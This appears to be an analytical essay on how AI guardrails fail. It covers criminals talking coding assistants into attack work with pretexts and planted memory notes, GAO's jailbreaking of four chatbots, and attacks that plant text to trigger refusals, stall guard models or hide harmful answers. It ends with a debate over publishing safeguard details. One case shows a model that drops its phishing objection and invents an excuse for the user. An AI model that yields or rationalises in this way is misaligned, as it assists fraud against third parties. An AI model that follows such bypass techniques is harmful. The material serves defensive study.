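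In one case, an operator planned to email tens of millions of old addresses to find out which still worked, and disguised the messages as account updates from a service called Tubely. When he asked about the legal position, the model objected that people on one of the lists had never signed up for Tubely, and described the plan as close to phishing. It dropped the objection after he replied that Tubely had once had about 50 million members. It also suggested that the other companies' names on the address lists were just labels chosen by his staff, although he hadn't said so and his own descriptions of the lists contradicted it.

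Some operators avoided repeating their claims. One fraudster, probably a Russian speaker, saved a note in the assistant's memory, which the software adds to later conversations. In it, he claimed to be a professional security tester with advance approval for every target, and told the assistant not to question his intentions. In the shop, a customer could do the same by writing "regional manager" in her own account record, if the assistant read that record before each chat. A service can reduce the risk by treating anything users write about themselves as an unverified claim, wherever the software stores it.

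Another operator, who was harvesting passwords and access keys from vulnerable websites, had approved 121 kinds of command in advance so that the coding assistant could run them without asking. He didn't have to trick the model, because approval prompts are there largely to protect users from the assistant's mistakes, and a malicious user can turn them off.

The operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus seem to have understood guardrails best. They divided their attacks among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, so that no agent had the whole plan, and they described the work in neutral terms. They broke into a series of organisations, mostly in South-East Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. Experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues on splitting tasks, and by Karne on softening the wording, make this success plausible. The operators could have learned both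 methods from published research or by trial and error.

Talos doesn't describe anyone extracting a system prompt or identifying a guard model. Many users know that these models help people test their own systems and rarely check who owns those systems, and the attackers appear to have relied on that.

Getting the model to comply was only part of the task. The bulk mailer's messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the period the logs cover, and the model spent much of its time fixing faults it had introduced. Talos concludes that attackers' existing skill largely determined how much they gained. Novices got programs that worked to some extent but couldn't improve them much. They also had to keep asking the model for repairs, which gave it more chances to detect what they were doing.

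### When the models pushed back

One novice wanted software for flooding websites with traffic, and told the model it was to test a home network's protection. After some questions about the target, the model wrote the tools. It began to object when large numbers of devices connected to the tools. The novice seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, but insisted that they were virtual machines (computers simulated in software). The model kept objecting, but by then the novice had a basic version of the tools.

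Talos concludes that guardrails accomplished little even when they engaged, but some of its other cases are more mixed. When a user asked a model to test a particular company's systems, the model replied that doing so without authorisation was illegal and asked for the address of a bug bounty programme or a written agreement. A public programme page is better evidence than the user's word because the company itself states there what outsiders may test. In another exchange, a model agreed to check for flaws it could observe without changing anything, but refused to alter a live system even for a bug bounty. At other times, users got models to comply just by repeating the words "bug bounty".

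In the records of one Portuguese-speaking operator, who may have been doing some legitimate consultancy, the model was similarly inconsistent. It refused to run an attack program against a live website and asked for written authorisation. It also declined to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. But in other conversations, the operator briefly claimed to own the site or server, and attacks on its login system followed. During one of the operator's attacks, the model tried about 1.9 million passwords, and none worked.

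A Chinese-speaking operator repeatedly described the work as a capture-the-flag contest, although the targets seem to have been live services, including surveillance cameras. The assistant found a way to view recordings without an account. It later ran an attack much like the one the Portuguese speaker's model had refused, but failed to take control of the server. Talos doesn't identify the models in these two cases, so one may have refused and the other complied because the models differed, not because the operators told different stories.

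A refusal also doesn't stop an attacker from switching to another model. When a model declined to look for weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram, a Spanish-speaking operator spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model, which lacked the usual refusals. That model found real flaws, and in at least one case the operator's agent copied a database of more than 1,300 users. The first model's refusal delayed the operator, but only the apps' owners could have fixed the flaws.

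Stricter refusals would have blocked legitimate work too. One apparently genuine researcher gave a model a file listing the sites a real bug bounty programme allowed outsiders to test, the sites it excluded and the payment for each class of flaw. The model cooperated, and the researcher collected more than 40 findings. A dishonest user could write a similar file, and a model that sees only the file can't tell whether the user is honest.

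Talos could study these people only because they carelessly left their logs where it could find them. More careful attackers may use more elaborate jailbreaks, or may find that a simple lie works just as well. Successful attackers probably also leave longer and more interesting records than people who gave up after one refusal. Talos chose its cases to show the breadth of what it found, and gives no totals for conversations, requests or refusals. Simple pretexts clearly work against deployed models, but nobody can calculate an attack success rate from these logs.

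### A covert test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts audits and investigations for Congress, ran a smaller set of tests in spring 2026. Its investigators covertly asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help planning attacks. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released on 18 November 2026, the requests triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. In less than 12 hours, they obtained information from each platform that could assist an attacker.

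Brinsa (2026) describes the tests in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report. GAO chose two scenarios and randomly assigned two platforms to each. The investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They first tried ready-made prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, which failed on all four platforms. They then succeeded by improvising, basing each new request on the chatbot's previous answers. They had planned to stop after 24 working hours without a result, but they bypassed each platform in less than half that time.

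The published prompts used in the static test no longer worked, perhaps because the developers had read them too. The investigators succeeded with an adaptive attack that used what they learned from the chatbots themselves.

GAO withheld the successful prompts, so it is hard to say which techniques worked. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists role-play, ciphers, disguised purposes and gradual escalation among the investigators' methods. But MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO withheld the methods as well as the prompts, so the list may cover well-known techniques rather than the ones that worked.

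A real novice might not have done as well as GAO's investigators, who used invented identities but had studied published attacks before they started. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

Enforcement against the accounts came too late to affect the tests. One company suspended an investigator's account after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories the following day, but GAO couldn't determine whether the deletions were safeguards or errors, according to Brinsa. Deleting a conversation does little to stop a user who has already copied it.

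### The companies' replies

OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three, just under 1%, fell short of its current policy. GAO maintained that ChatGPT had still provided information that could help an attacker. Both claims can be true because OpenAI counted individual responses, while GAO looked at whether its investigators eventually got what they wanted.

OpenAI also replayed the requests with GPT-6 Astra. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the newer model refused the prompts that had led to the three poor responses. This is encouraging, but a replay tests only fixed prompts, and the GAO team had succeeded by adapting its requests.

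All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests. Homeland Security News Wire lists the versions tested as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash. Google emphasised that these were earlier models. The results can't show how current models would perform, and checking the companies' claims would require repeating the tests.

SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, added that its moderation varies by account, and that the paid US accounts GAO used are lower risk than free or foreign ones. The investigators started with free accounts, then paid for Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits. Someone who knew that payment could also affect moderation would have another reason to subscribe. A payment record may help a company trace a user, but it is weak evidence of the user's intentions.

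Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, according to WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026). But the company said it couldn't verify GAO's findings and objected that the tests didn't support comparisons between models. It also objected that GAO hadn't measured how much the chatbots added to what investigators could have found without them.

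GAO accepted part of this, MeriTalk reports, agreeing that the tests captured a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to rank the platforms. GAO had tested each platform on only one of the two scenarios. The investigators also drew on outside sources and their own experience, so the finished plans did not come entirely from the chatbots. OpenAI asked GAO to clarify where the details had come from.

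GAO checked the material by consulting experts and visiting sites, and judged the plans largely viable despite errors such as inaccurate maps. But a viable plan doesn't show that the chatbot was necessary. *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that GAO thought a controlled comparison with ordinary web searches might be useful, but considered measuring any gain in speed outside the scope of its investigation. GAO's summary still credits the chatbots with turning existing information into plans within hours instead of weeks or months, although the investigators hadn't timed anyone doing the same work with a search engine.

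## Can guardrails be turned against the service they protect?

Most attackers want a chatbot to do something its operator has forbidden, but some want it to do less. A seller might not want shoppers to hear about a competitor's lamp, and the author of a malicious program might want a security scanner to stop reading it. Guardrails can help both because they work by stopping responses. They are also software that an outsider can mislead, overload or exploit.

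### A review that silences the assistant

Suppose a shopper asks a shop's assistant whether a certain lamp is bright enough to read by. The shop's software picks the five product reviews closest in meaning to the question and sends them to the model along with the question. A rival seller wrote one of the reviews. Its first line repeats the question, so the search ranks it highly, and the rest resembles a request for help making a weapon. The input guard model checks the question and reviews as one text and labels all of it as not allowed. The assistant tells the shopper it can't help, and she looks at another lamp.

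The shop may not notice, because a refusal looks like ordinary caution. It could instead check each review separately when a customer posts or edits it, and have the assistant use only the reviews that pass. But the guard model might also reject an honest review about a lamp that caught fire, and shoppers would miss a safety warning.

In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) tested this kind of attack, which they call jamming, on systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. Their attacker could question the system and edit one document of his own, but didn't know which models the system used. The document began with the target question, followed by 50 tokens. A program changed these tokens at random and kept the changes that moved the system's answer closer to a refusal.

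On six small open models, one such document stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had answered before, depending on the model and set-up. The researchers counted both safety refusals and replies that the system lacked the information. Documents made for the small models blocked answers to at most 13% of questions on larger models of the time, such as GPT-4o. The search took about 160 rounds of 32 variants on average, so the rival seller would have to edit his review about 5,000 times, which would be conspicuous.

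A cruder document that told the model to ignore the other documents needed no search and often worked better. SecAlign, which trains models to resist prompt injection, cut this attack's success rate to 10% or less in a test with 20 questions, but later adaptive attacks beat a defence of the same family.

Rephrasing each question before the search cut the original attack's success rate to between 2% and 16%. Even without an attack, rephrasing caused 5% to 14% of questions to lose their answers, though nearly as many gained one. A filter for unnatural text also worked well because the random changes had produced gibberish, but a fluently written review might pass it.

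*Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) used planted jailbreaks to trigger the model's refusals. One text could block several questions, so attackers with full knowledge of the system planted 785 texts to block 4,232 questions. A document can also cause a refusal without any attacker. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) introduces a test of harmless questions that models refuse because some of the retrieved material is harmful, and proposes adjusting the model's internal activity to reduce these refusals.

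### Blocking one person's requests

Many programs insert the user's text into a stored template before sending it to a model. An attacker who can change the template, for example by persuading someone to download a tampered one, can add text that makes a guard model block nearly everything the user sends.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, produced such text by starting with an openly harmful request and using a program to shorten and garble it while the guard model kept blocking it. About 30 characters of this text made Llama Guard 3 block more than 97% of legitimate requests, including maths problems and programming questions.

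That attack used the guard model's internal parameters. With black-box access, the success rate fell to between 51% and 87%, depending on where in the request the text appeared. Text developed on Llama Guard 3 caused Llama Guard 2 to block 66% of requests, but caused GPT-4o to block only 0.7%. An attacker who has identified a service's guard model could therefore prepare the text in advance, but would still need a way to insert it into the template.

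Zhang and colleagues tried two existing jailbreak defences, one that randomly alters the input and one that adds protective text. Both weakened the attack but left the guard models catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests. Inspecting the template when a user reports that everything is failing has much smaller drawbacks, and the researchers also recommend it.

### Malware that provokes a refusal

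Attackers already use this idea against AI systems that inspect suspicious files. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, June 2026) describes a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The file opened with text about classified weapons documents. This text had no function in the program, but it could trigger a scanner's guardrail and make the scanner return a refusal instead of an analysis. Software that treated the missing analysis as "nothing found" would then let the malware through.

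Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the file to several models. Claude's guardrail blocked the analysis in every set-up he tried. Gemini's blocked it when a program called the model directly, but not in the chatbot. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run Qwen model read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, the model had often begun to describe the malware correctly before the guardrail replaced its answer, so the outcome depended more on the guardrail than on the model's ability to recognise malware.

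ESET's *GuardBreaker* reports a similar attempt by a Russia-aligned group against a target in Ukraine. The group inserted a request for help building a nuclear weapon into a comment, which is text in a program that the computer ignores.

Such tricks are unreliable. In *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, Fetterman (2026) examined 84 malware samples containing text aimed at AI analysis. Some of the text falsely stated that a file was harmless, and some tried to disrupt the analysis. The best techniques shifted the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. The text has to be readable to work on a model, so defenders can search for it.

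Cohen recommends that a scanner never count a refusal as a pass. It should send the file to a conventional scanner, an isolated test computer or a person, and treat the planted text as evidence against the file. These extra checks take time, but ESET's Juraj Janosik says in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) that some may cost less than the AI analysis and that some are more reliable. The shop could apply the same principle by showing the ordinary product page whenever its assistant refuses to discuss a lamp.

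Anthropic's documentation included a test string that made Claude refuse, so that programmers could check how their software handled refusals. *Blocking Claude* explains that a website owner could put the string in a page to make Claude end any conversation in which it read that page. According to Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, the string also turned up in malware, and Anthropic had stopped it from working by May 2026. A test signal that only the programmer's own account could send would have been safer, although harder to set up.

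### Slowing a guard model down

Some guard models write an analysis before they give a verdict, and the assistant has to wait. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) exploited this delay by planting text that looked like part of a safety checklist, with extra risks to assess and more steps for each. The guard models worked through these steps, and in the main tests their analyses grew to between 13 and 63 times the normal length. Earlier attacks had used difficult puzzles, which had little effect because the guard models inspected the puzzles instead of solving them.

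The researchers developed the text using one open guard model, but it also worked on small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On a test shopping site, hidden text raised the average time per check from 1.3 to 35 seconds.

A time limit would prevent the longest delays, but the operator then has to decide whether to allow or block an action when its check times out. When a system with a 30-second limit allowed such actions by default, an AI agent entered payment details and completed a purchase even though ten of its checks had timed out. When the default was to block, the system blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of its ten tasks, compared with five without an attack.

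Zhou and colleagues argue that the attacker wins either way, but they used the same default for every action. The shop could let its assistant give opening times without a completed check, but send unchecked refunds to staff. An attacker could still create work for the staff, but couldn't get a refund just by slowing the guard model down. A long checklist in a review wouldn't slow the permission check on order lookups, because that check doesn't use a model.

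Delays can also spread. In a test where several AI agents shared a guard model, one poisoned document occupied it for more than 12 minutes, while other agents waited about two minutes. Giving each conversation its own guard model would contain the delay but require more computing power.

### A refusal that hides a harmful answer

The shop's assistant might apologise that it can't share customers' details, then give the neighbour's address anyway. An output guard model could miss the address because the apology makes the answer look safe.

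*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces this mistake to how developers build training data. They often collect harmless answers from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful answers from models that comply. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training set, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests are labeled "unharmful". A guard model trained on it can therefore learn to associate refusal phrases with safety, whatever else the answer contains.

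The researchers tested nine guard models from six families. They took harmful answers from two public test sets and inserted a refusal sentence at the beginning, middle or end. They tried three refusals and counted an answer as flipped if at least one changed the guard model's verdict from harmful to harmless. As a control, they did the same with three other sentences: an ordinary introduction, a remark about safety and an irrelevant fact about Paris.

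The table shows the results for 282 harmful answers with the sentence at the beginning. The percentages are shares of all 282, including answers the guard model had already missed. The last column shows the refusal test results after a repair the researchers tried on seven of the models.

| Guard model | Refusal added | Control sentence added | Refusal added, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
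| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% | 11.7% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% | 8.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% | not tested |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% | not tested |

Adding any sentence can change some verdicts, as the controls show, but refusals had a much larger effect on WildGuard and GuardReasoner. Both were trained on data in which refusals were almost always labeled harmless. The two Nemotron models, whose training data included more varied safe answers, showed almost no effect specific to refusals. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the training data caused the difference.

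More complete refusals had a stronger effect. A two-word refusal flipped WildGuard's verdict on 4.6% of the answers, while a full sentence of apology and refusal flipped 37.7%. Checking for refusals only at the start of an answer wouldn't solve the problem, because a refusal at the end flipped 59.4% of WildGuard's verdicts on the other test set. Smaller versions of a guard model were generally more vulnerable than larger ones, so an operator who chooses a small model to save time and money may increase this risk.

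These figures aren't attack success rates, because Feng and colleagues inserted the refusals into existing answers themselves. An attacker would have to get the main model to write an answer that both refuses and complies.

To repair the guard model, they identified the internal components most responsible for the mistake and switched them off, without retraining the rest. This took a few hours on one graphics processor and reduced the average flip rate across the seven models from 16.4% to 3.4%. The repair requires access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a guard model from another company couldn't do it.

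The repair also made the two Llama Guard models raise more false alarms, although they caught more harmful answers and the researchers' overall accuracy score barely changed on average. The reported scores imply that false alarms more than doubled, from about 79 to 168 out of 1,406 harmless answers for the smaller model. At the shop, each false alarm would block a reply that a customer should have received.

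### Ordinary bugs in guardrail software

Guardrails can also have the same kinds of flaws as other software. The US government's National Vulnerability Database lists one in Guardrails AI, a package that programmers use to check a model's inputs and outputs. According to the entry, *CVE-2024-45858*, when certain XML files (a common format for structured text) contained program code, the package ran that code on the user's computer.

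If the shop's programmer downloads a file of rules for checking refund replies and loads it into the package, any code hidden in the file could do whatever the programmer's account allows, perhaps including copying the refund system's password. A customer couldn't exploit this flaw just by typing in the chat window, because someone at the shop has to load the file.

The security company Mend.io lists version 0.5.10 as the fix in its entry *CVE-2024-45858* (2024). Installing it should take little time, though the shop would also need to check that its existing rules still work.

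The update doesn't remove every such risk. NVD's *CVE-2026-31233* describes another flaw, in versions up to 0.6.7. Programmers can add ready-made checks from an online collection, and the package runs each check's installation script without verifying it. An attacker who can publish a check there can therefore run code on the computer of anyone who installs it. The shop could write its own checks instead, but that would take more work, and its programmer might make new mistakes.

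## Should developers keep their guardrails secret?

In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published six rules for military ciphers. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should not depend on secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. The mathematician Claude Shannon put it more briefly in 1949 as "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public.

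Chatbot developers partly follow this principle. They publish many of the rules they want their models to follow, but usually keep the details of their guard models private.

### Why a cipher can be public

When the shop encrypts its customers' card numbers, it can use a published cipher that experts have spent years trying to break. Only the key, a long random number, has to stay secret. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and with a good cipher each wrong guess rules out only one of them. At a trillion guesses a second, trying half the keys would take about five billion billion years.

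Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why a key is a better secret than a design. The first is that an owner can use different keys at different times and in different places, which limits the damage when one leaks. If a former employee copies the key a shop uses to encrypt card numbers, for example, the shop can generate a new key and re-encrypt the numbers with the same cipher. The second is that people can calculate how long it would take to guess a random key, which they can't do for a hidden design.

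Most guardrails have nothing like a key. The useful secret is the boundary they enforce, and the assistant reveals a little of it whenever it pays or refuses a claim. A customer could find the £100 limit this way in ten requests. If the shop changed the limit to £90, she could find the new one the same way. Replacing a guard model takes far more work than generating a key, and the new model may miss many of the same requests. A few defences, such as DataSentinel, include a random key, but Nasr and colleagues still bypassed DataSentinel.

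Princeton CITP accepts that some secrets can't be protected by an encryption key. A navy can't encrypt a troopship, so it has to hide the ship's route. A guard model's blind spots are a similar secret, but they are easier to discover because any customer can test for them.

### What researchers have proved about filters

Two theoretical papers show why nobody should expect a filter that reliably stops every forbidden request, the kind of filter a developer could publish without worrying.

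Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, studied filters that judge a text by its meaning, as most guard models are meant to do, rather than by whether it contains a listed word. Their first argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program behaves in some forbidden way. A filter that has to judge any code a chatbot might write faces the same problem. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, because it concerns idealised ones with unlimited memory.

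Their second argument covers texts of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answer into any reversible code the user describes, that the user may know how to decode it, and that a coded answer is as forbidden as the original. For example, a customer might ask the shop's assistant to give a neighbour's house number as a day of the week. The assistant replies "Tuesday", and an output filter that checks only this word can't determine whether it stands for a house number or a delivery day.

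The proof generalises this example. For any permitted reply and any forbidden one, some reversible code turns the forbidden reply into the permitted one. The user may know that code, so the filter would have to block the permitted reply too. The same reasoning applies to every reply, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

This proof doesn't cover filters that also read the customer's request, and such a filter might detect the strange instruction about days of the week. The model must also apply the code correctly, which models in 2023 often failed to do without extra software. Models have probably improved at this, since the ciphers in Zhu and colleagues' tests confused a small model much more than a large one.

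Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", in which a user collects permitted pieces in separate conversations and assembles them into something forbidden. In the extreme case, the filter permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", and the user asks for the forbidden text one binary digit at a time. This works only if the input filter lets the questions through. In more ordinary cases, the user also has to know how the pieces fit together. Kothamasu and colleagues' experiments with divided tasks show that the approach can work in practice.

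These results still leave an operator several options. The shop could restrict its assistant to a list of approved questions and answers, which would make it much safer but much less useful. It could also control what each user can reach and monitor users for abuse. Glukhov and colleagues recommend such measures because they regard this as a computer security problem, where defenders routinely manage risks they can't eliminate.

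*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some models, no filter that is faster and less powerful than the model can tell harmful messages from innocent ones. The proof assumes that the filter can't use the model's internals and must accept nearly all innocent messages. The result holds even if the filter's designers can test the model as often as they like.

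The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are puzzles that someone can create quickly but that take anyone else a long time to solve. One well-known kind requires the solver to square a number over and over, keeping only the remainder after division by *n*, the product of two secret prime numbers. For example, if the primes are 7 and 11, *n* is 77, and the task might be to start from 2 and square ten times. A solver has to work through 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on until the tenth step gives 16. The puzzle's creator knows the primes, so she can take a shortcut. She multiplies 6 by 10 (each prime minus one) to get 60, finds that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculates 2⁴, which is also 16. In a real puzzle, the primes are too large for the solver to find, and the creator can require as many squarings as she likes.

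The attacker in the proof encrypts a forbidden request, using the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random digits. The attacker then writes a message with a language model, using these digits in place of the random numbers that normally pick among plausible words. The result might be a pleasant message about a lamp. The target model works backwards from the words to the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the message from a harmless one.

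Ordinary chatbots aren't known to do this, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may be contrived. But they argue that weaknesses that once looked artificial have led to real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million in a 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. They also prove a similar result for outputs, where even a filter with more computing time than the model can't recognise the harmful answers, though they construct both the model and the definition of harm for that proof.

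Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe. Their theorems rule out a method that works for every model, but don't show that the filters around any particular commercial model must fail. They also don't rule out training the model to refuse, or monitoring its internal activity as OpenAI does for some uses.

These results hold even if the developer keeps the filter secret. The attacker in Ball and colleagues' proof doesn't need to know anything about the filter, and a user can choose a code for the assistant's replies without knowing which replies the filter permits. Secrecy may still delay an attack or make it require more effort, and how much this helps depends on how attackers and defenders learn.

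### The hidden pit and the hidden camera

Programmers often say that there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Swire (2004), in *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, explains that each can be right in its own setting, depending on how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. Openness makes sense when disclosure mainly helps defenders, for example because outside experts can find and fix mistakes, and secrecy makes sense when it mainly helps attackers, as with a military plan. The choice is hardest when disclosure would help both a great deal.

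Swire, a law professor, illustrated the idea in an earlier draft, *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001). A pit covered with leaves may stop the first trespasser on a path, but it won't stop others who saw him fall. The owner can dig new pits and fill in old ones, so each attack is more like a first attack. But a trespasser can walk past a hidden camera many times without learning that it is there. Secrecy therefore loses most of its value when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and tell others.

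All three conditions usually hold for an input guard model, which resembles the pit. A customer can see when it blocks a message, change the wording and post the result on a forum. Account-level monitoring is more like the camera. If the shop announced that it reviews any account with three damage claims in a month, dishonest customers would stop at two. Without the announcement, they would have to risk several accounts to find the limit, and even then might not know what prompted the review.

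Chatbots also differ from the software that many of Swire's critics had in mind. In a mailing-list exchange preserved in Aitel's *Security & Obscurity* (2004), Swire answered the objection that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. He said this isn't always true of a program on someone else's computer. A chatbot runs on its operator's computers, so the operator can record each attempt and close the account. Secrecy helps an operator that does this more than one that lets attackers keep trying without consequence. Someone who downloads an open guard model, however, can test it in private for as long as they like.

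### When openness helps both sides equally

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson argued that making flaws easier or harder to find might make no difference to security. He started from a model of software testing in which testers find the easiest flaws first, so progress slows. After a long period of testing, the chance that the next test reveals a security failure is roughly *K*/*t*, where *t* is the amount of testing so far and *K* depends on the software's initial quality.

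With *K* equal to 1, if testers spend 1,000 hours on an open system, an attacker will then need about 1,000 hours to find another flaw. If hiding the design makes flaws ten times harder for everyone to find, the testers' 1,000 hours accomplish only what 100 hours would on the open system, so more flaws remain. But the attacker also searches ten times more slowly, which cancels out the advantage of having more flaws to find, so the attacker still needs about 1,000 hours.

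For a chatbot, the benefits of openness to attackers and defenders often won't cancel out, because the developer's staff can read the system prompt and study the guard model whatever the company publishes. Secrecy slows down only outsiders. If the staff do all the testing in the example, they remove as many flaws under secrecy as they would in the open, but an attacker needs about 10,000 hours instead of 1,000. This relative advantage shrinks as outsiders do more of the testing. If outside testers add 100,000 hours of work in either case, the attacker needs about 110,000 hours against the closed system and 101,000 against the open one. If openness attracted more testers, it could easily make the system harder to attack than secrecy would.

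The calculation also assumes that each repair removes a flaw without adding another. This may not hold for guard models and trained refusals, since training a model against some attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. Anderson thought that openness can matter. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (2005), he wrote that his theorem had caused consternation because people took it as a general claim that open systems are no better than closed ones.

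One imbalance he discusses is especially relevant to chatbots. He imagines a system with a million flaws, each so obscure that finding it would take a billion hours on average. An attacker needs to find only one, which takes about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours finds about 1,000 of the flaws, so the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is about 0.1%. Chatbots have a similar problem because a forbidden request can be worded in a great many ways. Repairing individual jailbreaks may therefore achieve little, whether outsiders report them or staff find them in secret.

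### What the public gains from openness

Published rules also help people who aren't looking for flaws. OpenAI says its Model Spec lets people tell whether surprising behaviour is intended or a mistake. If the model refuses a harmless request, the user can then argue that the model broke its rules or that the rule behind the refusal is bad. The company says public feedback has led to many changes in the document.

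A customer with an undamaged £160 coat would benefit in the same way if the shop's returns page said staff review refunds above £100. She would know to expect a delay and wouldn't think the assistant had rejected her claim. A dishonest customer would learn the limit too, but could have found it anyway.

Openness can also make companies deal with problems they would rather ignore. Swire argues that government agencies and companies with market power tend to keep more secret than is good for society. Anderson describes vendors that fixed security flaws only after bad publicity. His team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent all nine months arguing about which department was to blame.

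However, some disclosures clearly help attackers. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared software flaws disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more targets, and it raised the risk of a first attack after the flaw was reported. This is good evidence for caution about publishing a working jailbreak. It is much weaker evidence for caution about publishing a refund policy, because a policy doesn't give the reader a ready-made way around it.

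The tests in *Persona Guardrail* are more relevant to published rules. In those tests, even attackers who had the exact list of requests that a guard model allowed gained only a modest advantage. A developer could reasonably publish its general policy and share that list only with chosen testers.

### What developers and governments publish

OpenAI updated its Model Spec, a policy document, on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the Spec now has five central values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version, OpenAI said it intended the document to cover every reason for its models to refuse a request. An attacker can learn from the Spec what OpenAI wants its models to refuse, but the document leaves out the details of their training and doesn't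 describe all the monitoring and other controls around them.

The October update shows how publication can make a company answerable for its choices. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects, the unwanted consequences of a model's actions, is now a user-level principle, according to the public list of changes. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, regretted the change because users can explicitly override principles at that level, although an assessment from one of Anthropic's models was that it would make no practical difference. An attacker could learn from the same line that users can override the principle, but critics couldn't have objected to the change if OpenAI had kept the document private.

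Anthropic publishes a constitution describing the values and character it wants Claude to have. It is separate from the one that Sharma and colleagues used to train guard models. thezvi contrasts the focus on character in Claude's constitution with the rules of action in the Model Spec. A description of good character probably gives attackers fewer exact conditions to satisfy, but it also gives users less to cite when they think a refusal was wrong.

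Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps, much as xAI does for Grok. Published prompts let outsiders check the claims in a company's policy documents. For instance, OpenAI promises never to use system messages in its own products to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. Readers could much better judge whether the company keeps that promise if they could see those messages.

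The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, advises operators not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. This is sensible, given how many models reveal their prompts when asked. The shop can follow this advice without publishing its instructions, as long as it keeps passwords and customers' details out of them and makes sure that the refund tool would still enforce the limit if everyone read them.

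Developers have stronger reasons to withhold working copies of their guard models and the thresholds at which their systems block a message or review an account. An ordinary user gains little from knowing that a guard model blocks anything with a score above 0.7, whereas an attacker could use that number to measure how close an attempt is to getting through. Developers can describe how they built a guard model and how often it fails without releasing the model itself, as Anthropic has done. Complete secrecy has a drawback here too, since Feng and colleagues could repair some guard models only because those models were open.

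Some AI safety rules call for public disclosure but let developers withhold sensitive details. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. They may remove details where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the complete version for five years. Under the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter agree to publish summaries of their safety documents when this is needed to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but the EU's AI Office receives fuller versions.

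Both sets of rules let companies withhold text to protect commercial secrets as well as safeguards. Readers therefore can't tell whether a missing passage protects the public, the company's business or both. They have to rely on the company's explanation or on an official who can see the full text.

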